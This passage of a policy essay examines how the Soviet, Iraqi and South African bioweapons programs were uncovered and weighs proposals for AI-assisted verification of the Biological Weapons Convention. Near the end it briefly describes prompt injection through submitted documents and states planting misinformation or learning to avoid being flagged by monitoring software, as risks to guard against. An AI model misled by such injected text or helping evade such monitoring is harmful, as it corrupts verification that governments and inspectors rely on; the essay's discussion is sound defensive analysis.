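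The affair also made a true accusation harder to believe. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) point out in *Yellow Rain* that the US government repeated the toxin charge in its reports to Congress on Soviet treaty violations from 1984 to 1987. The Defense Intelligence Agency's 1986 pamphlet made the toxin charge in the same sentence as the charge that the Soviet Union had an offensive biological weapons program. A reader who had heard about the bees had good reason to doubt both. Nobody can measure how much this delayed acceptance of the real program, but the government would have been easier to believe if it had dropped the weaker charge. According to ADST, the government has never dropped it.

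Tucker saw the same faults in August 1998, when American cruise missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The US government accused the factory of making a nerve agent, and the main public evidence was one soil sample. No laboratory in a neutral country had confirmed the result, and nobody had taken control samples to rule out a harmless source, such as pesticide.

### How far the pattern holds

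Historians know these three programs well because insiders talked, inspectors got in or a government fell, so choosing them favors human sources. If satellite images had exposed a fourth program and another government had quietly pressed the state to close it, there might be no defector's memoir or public hearing, and the program would be missing from the table.

Intelligence agencies also keep technical successes secret to protect their methods, while defectors give interviews. Koblentz thinks American intelligence on the Soviet program and on Iraq's before 1991 was "better than commonly understood". He has a point, because the agencies correctly judged that both programs existed, and did so well before either state admitted it. They were much less accurate about the programs' size and location.

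Intelligence successes that are still secret are unlikely to change much in the account of how Iraq's program was uncovered, because planners with access to classified intelligence left Al Hakam off their target list. There is no similar way to check this for the Soviet Union.

The three cases show how outsiders learned about these programs, but because all three were discovered, they cannot show how often defectors, satellites or inspectors fail to reveal one. The physical reasons for weak warning still apply to undiscovered programs, where a fermenter is just as ambiguous.

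Japan's program, which ran from the 1930s to 1945, mostly fits the pattern. China accused Japan of spreading plague during the war, after its own people fell ill. Most of the detail came later from the program's staff. According to Smithson, the Red Army learned a great deal from captured members of Unit 731, the program's main organization. The United States gave the unit's chief immunity from prosecution in exchange for his account. Rhodesia's program was so small that a satellite would have had almost nothing to photograph. Outsiders learned most of what they know about it from former members of the security forces.

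The early American program is an exception. Smithson writes that American publications on the possible uses of biological weapons helped persuade Moscow to expand its own work after the Second World War. Soviet analysts could learn of American interest from these publications because the United States allowed them to be published. Open-source intelligence is much less useful against a state that controls what its scientists and newspapers print.

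Technical sources were most useful when a person had already said where to look, as at Vozrozhdeniye Island, or when they were used to check a person's account, as with the wind records from Sverdlovsk. In Iraq, aerial photographs guided the inspectors, but American photo interpreters at first objected when UNSCOM's findings contradicted their own. Rolf Ekeus, the commission's chairman, arranged joint sessions at which inspectors who had been inside the buildings explained why pictures taken from 13 miles up had misled the analysts. Smithson reports that the analysts' interpretations improved, and she recommends that intelligence agencies regularly consult former inspectors, weapons scientists and the people who install equipment in biological laboratories around the world.

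## What the record implies for monitoring with AI

In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had rejected a draft inspection protocol for the treaty in 2001. By early December 2026 the US government had published no design for the AI system, and there was no public sign that anyone had built or tested one. The three historical programs can still help in judging the idea, because historians now know where much of the evidence against them was while outsiders were looking for it.

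### The American proposal and its reception

Trump gave the subject less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, and neither the White House nor the State Department followed up with a plan. The blog's author, who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, had expected at least a working paper at the December 2025 session in Geneva, but the US delegation held a lunchtime event instead. Its flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion that would start with the question "What exactly is AI?" and cover how AI could help with verification and enforcement.

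Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave the main speech. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect and investigate attacks, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said AI might eventually support verification as well, but his last paragraph returned to verification without connecting it to AI. The Trench reports that the American speakers avoided questions about how anyone would establish that such a system worked.

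In CBW Events (2025), a series of reports on the treaty's meetings, the British analyst Richard Guthrie also found much unresolved, but he took DiNanno's presence as a sign of serious political attention. Officials of DiNanno's rank had rarely attended these meetings before.

In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025), Lucas Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that Russia quickly called the proposal "brilliant". He said no expert expected AI to fill the gap in the treaty by itself, but he urged governments to use the opportunity because Washington had resisted talk of verification for decades and might soon lose interest.

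Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told a General Assembly committee in a written statement that governments should decide what verification should achieve before they choose the tools (Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*). This order is better because software that helps a health ministry complete a form needs different data from software that searches for hidden factories, and a mistake in that search could lead to a false accusation.

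The most concrete plan came from outside government. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* proposes a voluntary one-year trial that would use only existing declarations and public data. The system would produce questions for states to answer, not verdicts. The measures of success would be how complete the declarations became, how many questions states resolved and whether users found the process fair. These measures suit a diplomatic aid, but a system could do well on all of them without being able to find a secret program.

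In February 2026, the treaty's members agreed that the 2027 review conference should create a new group on compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The United States wanted the group to consider only the treaty's first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have, but many delegations objected.

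In August the United States questioned a reference to "legally-binding" measures. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates ended that session with provisional agreement on 93.5 percent of the text, though none of it is final unless they accept the whole. The only working paper listed at the opening was Iran's, on attacks on medical and biological facilities. Iran and Russia were the two states that had objected in recent sessions, so Russia's praise for Trump's idea had not made the talks easier.

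Trump spoke about AI again at the General Assembly in September 2026, but The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) does not list biological weapons among the main topics. When the working group's last scheduled session opened on December 7, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

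### Where the decisive facts were

For each historical case, we can ask whether the decisive fact was already recorded somewhere a machine could have read it. The table sorts the main facts by where they were at the time.

| Fact | Where it was | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause illness | Reports of monkey experiments from the 1950s and 1960s | Recorded and accessible |
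| The wind blew south from Compound 19 on April 2, 1979 | Airport weather reports, with a copy in Colorado | Recorded and accessible |
| Who died in Sverdlovsk, and how | Hospital files, autopsy notes and a KGB list | Recorded but locked away |
| Iraq bought 39 tons of growth medium in 1988 | Suppliers' sales files | Recorded but locked away |
| A South African state laboratory supplied poisons to the security forces | A list in a private trunk | Recorded but locked away |
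| Where the Sverdlovsk victims spent their days | Relatives' and survivors' memories | Known only to people |
| The size and purpose of Biopreparat | Its managers, and decrees that no outsider could see | In practice, known only to people |
| Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads | Iraqi officials and soldiers | In practice, known only to people |

The accessible facts did not expose a program by themselves. The wind records were useful only once Matthew Meselson's team knew where the victims had been, and the monkey experiments provided evidence about a disease but not about a Soviet laboratory. But a thorough search of the medical literature in 1980 could have removed the main objection to an airborne release and kept American analysts from theorizing that infected meat caused a second wave of deaths.

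The "yellow rain" affair is a similar example. An AI system that read Chinese journals could have found the 1977 article on bee droppings in an afternoon, if somebody had asked about yellow spots without mentioning weapons. In both cases, a little reading would have corrected an argument about evidence that people already had, which is valuable but different from discovering a program.

AI can use closed records only after their owner or a court releases them. Some would have been easy to obtain. American intelligence analysts, for example, needed no foreign government's consent to see the Commerce Department's licenses for microbes sent to Iraq. Private companies in friendly countries held the growth-medium records. Linking such records is probably the best use of AI that the Iraqi case suggests, but it first requires a legal right to the data.

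AI could have done very little to uncover what only insiders knew. It can translate an interview or compare witnesses' accounts, but only after someone has talked. The decrees about Biopreparat were secret, and outsiders learned their contents only when an insider such as Vladimir Pasechnik left the country or the government guarding them fell.

### Scientific papers and trade records

Georgetown Security Studies Review describes how an AI system might combine publications, patents, budgets and purchasing notices, then alert a human analyst to sudden changes, such as an active laboratory that stops publishing. American analysts did something like this by hand with Soviet papers in the 1980s. AI could now do it for every country and in every major language.

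Gaps in published research are hard to interpret. An AI system would have flagged the poor publications of Sergei Popov's former colleagues sooner than he noticed them, but it could not have determined whether the cause was renewed secrecy or a shortage of money.

An AI monitoring system would also pick up more about countries that publish more. The article warns that such a system may flag open, wealthy states too often and overlook places with little public data. Of the 113 states that submitted declarations under the BWC in 2025, 74 restricted access to them, so a system that relied on public declarations would mainly cover states that had chosen to be open. A system run for all BWC members could presumably use the restricted declarations too, but those could still be incomplete. The US State Department says, for example, that Russia has never declared its defense ministry's sites.

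False declarations can still be exposed when good public evidence exists. South Africa kept describing Project Coast as defensive for two years after its own scientists had testified in public that they made poisons for killing people. Software that compared the declarations with the testimony would have found the contradiction at once, but so would a diplomat who followed the news. This suggests that governments sometimes lack the will to raise an inconsistency more than the means to find it.

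Trade data look more promising. Customs statistics have a separate heading for prepared culture media, the product Iraq bought in bulk. A sudden import of 40 tons would stand out in a country with a small pharmaceutical industry, but it might go unnoticed in one with large vaccine makers. Import figures also exclude any medium a country makes itself.

DiNanno and the Georgetown article both recommend using AI to screen orders of synthetic DNA. Screening could stop a private buyer or alert a government to one. It would be less likely to reveal a state program that could make its own DNA or, like Iraq's, relied on microbes taken from nature.

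### Construction at Sergiyev Posad

In October 2024 the *Washington Post* reported in *Satellite images show major expansion at Russian site with secret bioweapons past* that commercial satellite pictures showed about ten new buildings at the military biological site near Sergiyev Posad, northeast of Moscow. The buildings had gone up since 2022 and had more than 250,000 square feet of space. Specialists who studied the pictures pointed to rows of air-handling units on the roofs, which are typical of laboratories for very dangerous microbes. Russian officials had described the site's work as defense against bioterrorism and epidemics.

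These pictures are good evidence that Russia has spent heavily on the site, and they show roughly when the work began and how large it is. They also make it likely that the site has a high-containment laboratory. But they cannot show which microbes are inside or what the scientists want to do with them, and the BWC allows countries to build such laboratories for defense.

Outsiders already had reason to watch the site before satellite images showed a change there, because the Soviet government had declared a military microbiology branch in the town in 1987.

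AI is well suited to that job. Interpreters in the 1950s compared pictures of Vozrozhdeniye Island taken two years apart, but software can compare images of thousands of sites every week and pick out new construction. This would give inspectors or diplomats a reason to ask questions before workers have enclosed the buildings.

Searching for unknown sites is much harder, because the software needs examples of what to look for. In 1991 American analysts used two refrigerated bunkers at Salman Pak as a model and wrongly suspected similar ones across Iraq. Software trained on the same two bunkers would have repeated the error.

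Scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate for the chemical weapons treaty, propose a more modest use of satellite images. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI could help inspectors assess a site's surrounding terrain and access routes before they travel.

### Unusual outbreaks

News of an outbreak is harder to suppress than it was in the Soviet Union. The smallpox cases in Aralsk stayed unknown abroad for thirty years, and the Sverdlovsk deaths for six months. Today patients, relatives and hospital staff have phones, and AI can search local news and social media in many languages for reports of an unexplained illness. A system that copied these reports as they appeared would preserve them even if the authorities later removed the originals, as the KGB removed Sverdlovsk's hospital files.

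Learning of a death or an outbreak early does not establish its cause. Foreigners soon knew about the death at a Russian plague institute in October 2026, but the official accounts conflicted. Because natural outbreaks are far more common than attacks or laboratory accidents, a system that flagged every unusual cluster of cases would mostly find natural disease. If a government accused a neighbor each time, others would soon stop listening.

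Georgetown Security Studies Review expresses hope that AI-supported analysis of microbes could help investigators distinguish engineered outbreaks from natural ones. Such analysis might help when someone has altered the microbe, but the Sverdlovsk strain was natural. A test for engineering would have come back negative, giving the Soviet government another argument that tainted meat caused the outbreak.

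### Declarations and material balances

AI could help soonest with the large amount of paper that inspectors already have but cannot easily use. The OPCW advisers found that nearly a third of the roughly 90 states that submit declarations use nonstandard formats, and some of these declarations are handwritten. A declaration may be anywhere from half a page to more than 2,000 pages long, in any of six languages, and staff enter the nonstandard data manually. As a result, the organization lacks the structured records it needs to look for trends and anomalies.

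The advisers recommend a system that would turn declarations into searchable data and help staff find mismatches between one country's declared exports and another's declared imports. They drew on the experience of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has begun developing such tools for nuclear declarations and already uses its own chatbot. The tools and the chatbot run on computers with no outside connection. The agency keeps each document as the state submitted it, including any errors, and leaves every decision that matters for verification to people. The advisers want the chemical inspectorate to adopt the same rules and start with a small trial.

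None of this transfers directly to biology. The chemical treaty requires its members to declare certain chemicals and trade in them, which gives two sets of figures to compare. The BWC imposes no such requirement for growth medium or fermenters. Its members would first have to agree on new declarations, and in August 2026 they were still arguing over whether future measures could be legally binding.

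UNSCOM's experience in Iraq shows how AI might help once inspectors have the data. By the summer of 1994 the commission had evidence of growth medium at two sites, but nobody had connected the two findings. A system that could search all the commission's notes and pictures might have linked them months before Israeli officials told UNSCOM the full quantity of medium. It could also have worked out how Iraq numbered its purchase orders and listed the missing ones.

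After Hussein Kamel fled, Iraq handed over more than half a million pages in one day. AI could now do a first reading of such a collection within hours, so that inspectors could question officials before they agreed on a story. This may be the largest practical gain AI could have brought in any of the three cases, though it would have come after the program was already exposed.

AI would have made little difference to other parts of the work. Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack could tell from mouse droppings that someone had moved the drums at Al Adile. A camera could have recorded the droppings, but only if Iraq had let an inspector in to point it at them.

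### How many alarms would be false

Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that an AI system examines 10,000 biological facilities, of which 20 are weapons sites. If it detects 90 percent of the weapons sites and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless facilities, it will flag 18 weapons sites and about 100 harmless facilities. Only about 15 percent of its flags will be correct.

Such a system would still be useful, because it would cut a list of 10,000 places to 118 and keep nearly all the important ones. But an official who heard that it was "99 percent accurate" on harmless sites might suppose that a flagged laboratory was almost certainly guilty, when the odds were more than five to one that it was innocent. In a country with 10,000 facilities and no weapons program, the system would still wrongly flag 100 of them.

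A second source, such as supplier invoices, changes the result if its errors are independent of the first's. A harmless site that looks suspicious in one source is then no more likely than any other harmless site to look suspicious in the second. The table assumes that both sources have the same error rates.

| Rule for flagging a site | Weapons sites flagged | Harmless sites flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
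|---|---|---|---|
| One source flags it | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| Both sources flag it, with independent errors | 16 | 1 | 94% |
| Both flag it, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 16 | 50 | 25% |
| Either source flags it | 20 | 199 | 9% |

The odds that a randomly chosen facility is a weapons site are 1 to 499. A flag is 90 times as likely at a weapons site as at a harmless one (90 percent divided by 1 percent), so one flag raises the odds to 90 to 499. An independent second flag multiplies them by 90 again, to about 16 to 1. But requiring two flags means missing about four of the 20 weapons sites, compared with two when only one flag is required.

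Independent sources are harder to get than people tend to assume. In 1980, three publications carried the same anonymous writer's story of the Sverdlovsk accident. Two AI systems trained on the same satellite images would probably make many of the same mistakes about air filters and fences. UNSCOM's evidence on growth medium was stronger because its sources had different interests.

The arithmetic also explains why human sources mattered so much. Suppose a defector names 50 sites, of which 20 are weapons sites. The same AI system would flag 18 of those 20 and probably none of the 30 harmless ones. Its results improve because a much larger share of the sites it checks are weapons sites, even though the software is unchanged.

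The real error rates of an AI monitoring system would be difficult to establish because developers would need many confirmed weapons sites to test it on, and most of the known ones date from before 1992. If a system recognized 18 out of 20 test sites, its true detection rate would probably be between about 68 and 99 percent. That range would apply only if the next secret program resembled the old ones, and a government that knows what the software looks for can build something different.

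### Forged records and official denials

The figures in Iraq's forged receipts for growth medium agreed with each other. An AI system asked to look for inconsistencies in the numbers would have found none, and might have cleared Iraq. Forensic examiners exposed the forgery by studying the physical sheets.

Forgery is now easier because AI can produce invoices, laboratory notes and emails that agree in every detail, and because many genuine records never exist on paper. The best protection is a copy held by someone else. Although Iraq could rewrite its own receipts, it could not alter the sales files in Britain and Switzerland.

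False evidence can also come from accusers, as it did during the Korean War and in the story of Iraq's mobile laboratories. Georgetown Security Studies Review warns that states or private groups might feed misinformation to a monitoring system. Someone who wanted a rival investigated could plant a trail of suspicious purchases.

The OPCW advisers warn of prompt injection, in which text slipped into a language model's input misleads the model into giving harmful answers or leaking secrets. A document submitted for analysis may contain such text. The advisers recommend strict access controls and a full record of who changed or approved each entry. This record helps investigators trace an error to its origin, but it does not prove that the original document was truthful.

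Moscow showed for years that a government can deny having a weapons program without forging evidence. A government today can also dismiss a genuine photograph or recording as AI-generated, or object that nobody can explain how an AI system reached its conclusion. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review argues that states are unlikely to accept "black box" judgments, and proposes giving them the reasons for each concern and time to reply in writing. This would be fair to an innocent state, but it would also show a guilty one what it had to explain away, as UNSCOM probably did for Iraq when it published the amount of missing growth medium.

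An AI system is better suited to producing first leads than to confirming them, because a skeptical government will want to see the invoice, sample or witness that the system found. If that evidence is convincing, it matters little how the system found it.

### The case for optimism

The best reply to this is that the historical record comes from a time when information was scarce. An analyst studying Sverdlovsk in 1979 had some secret photographs, a few émigrés and a censored press. Analysts today have daily commercial satellite images, searchable journals, online trade statistics and posts by many people about their work and illnesses. A job advertisement or a message to friends may now contain details that only a neighbor or an employee would once have known. AI can read nearly all of this at low cost, so searches that nobody would have paid for in 1979 are now routine.

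AI could also make up for a shortage of specialists. After the cuts that followed 1969, using software to continue the departing experts' reading might have preserved some of what they knew. Lentzos likewise thinks AI could help identify patterns in research and production without endangering legitimate work or commercial secrets.

Much of this argument is persuasive. A country that needed foreign suppliers and could not control its citizens' telephones would find it harder to hide purchases like those Iraq made in the 1980s. Modern AI can clearly read the material, so doubts about its ability are no longer a good objection.

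The argument is weaker where it assumes that more data will include the relevant data. Most of the new information concerns ordinary life and lawful business, and states disguise weapons programs to look like both. More records about a vaccine plant do not help if the plant really makes vaccine on most days, as many Soviet plants did. A program as small as Roodeplaat's, with a few scientists and no large stocks, would leave hardly any trace in trade figures or satellite images. The states of greatest concern can also still restrict what their scientists publish.

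The optimists' case is strongest for programs that are large, depend on imports or operate in fairly open societies. For a closed state with its own industry, much still depends on whether an insider decides to talk.

### Protecting human sources and inspections

AI may make it more dangerous for insiders to disclose a weapons program. The tools that help an analyst connect scattered records can also help a security service work out which employee copied a file or met a foreigner. Iraq threatened its weapons scientists with death for talking, and Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet program. Governments that want insiders to come forward have to offer them safe ways to make contact, asylum and protection for their families, and better software does not make these easier to provide.

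Monitoring systems could also expose sources. A fair system must show why it flagged a site, and that explanation may reveal that someone inside supplied a detail. One safeguard is to keep reports from human sources out of the shared system and use them only to decide where to look for evidence that can be shown. UNSCOM used Israel's tip about growth medium this way.

Governments also need specialists who will listen to weapons scientists. Popov, by his own account, waited eight years for a debriefing. If governments fund AI by cutting the number of specialists who can question these scientists, they will lose more than they gain.

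The promise of remote analysis as a cheaper substitute poses a similar risk to inspections. Remote analysis appeals to governments because it keeps foreigners out of their laboratories, and a state with something to hide has the most reason to prefer it. Lentzos argues that AI can add to human and institutional trust but cannot replace it, and that verification will need several layers, including site visits where necessary. She cites a study by King's College London and VERTIC, a British treaty verification group, which concluded that no single measure can ensure compliance.

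Negotiators could protect inspections by writing the procedure into any agreement. If the software flagged a site, the state would be asked to explain, and inspectors would visit if the answer was unsatisfactory. Their findings would take precedence over the software's. Inspectors should also visit some sites chosen at random, including ones the software has classified as harmless. Otherwise a state could evade inspection by learning how to avoid being flagged, and nobody would know how many weapons sites the software had missed.
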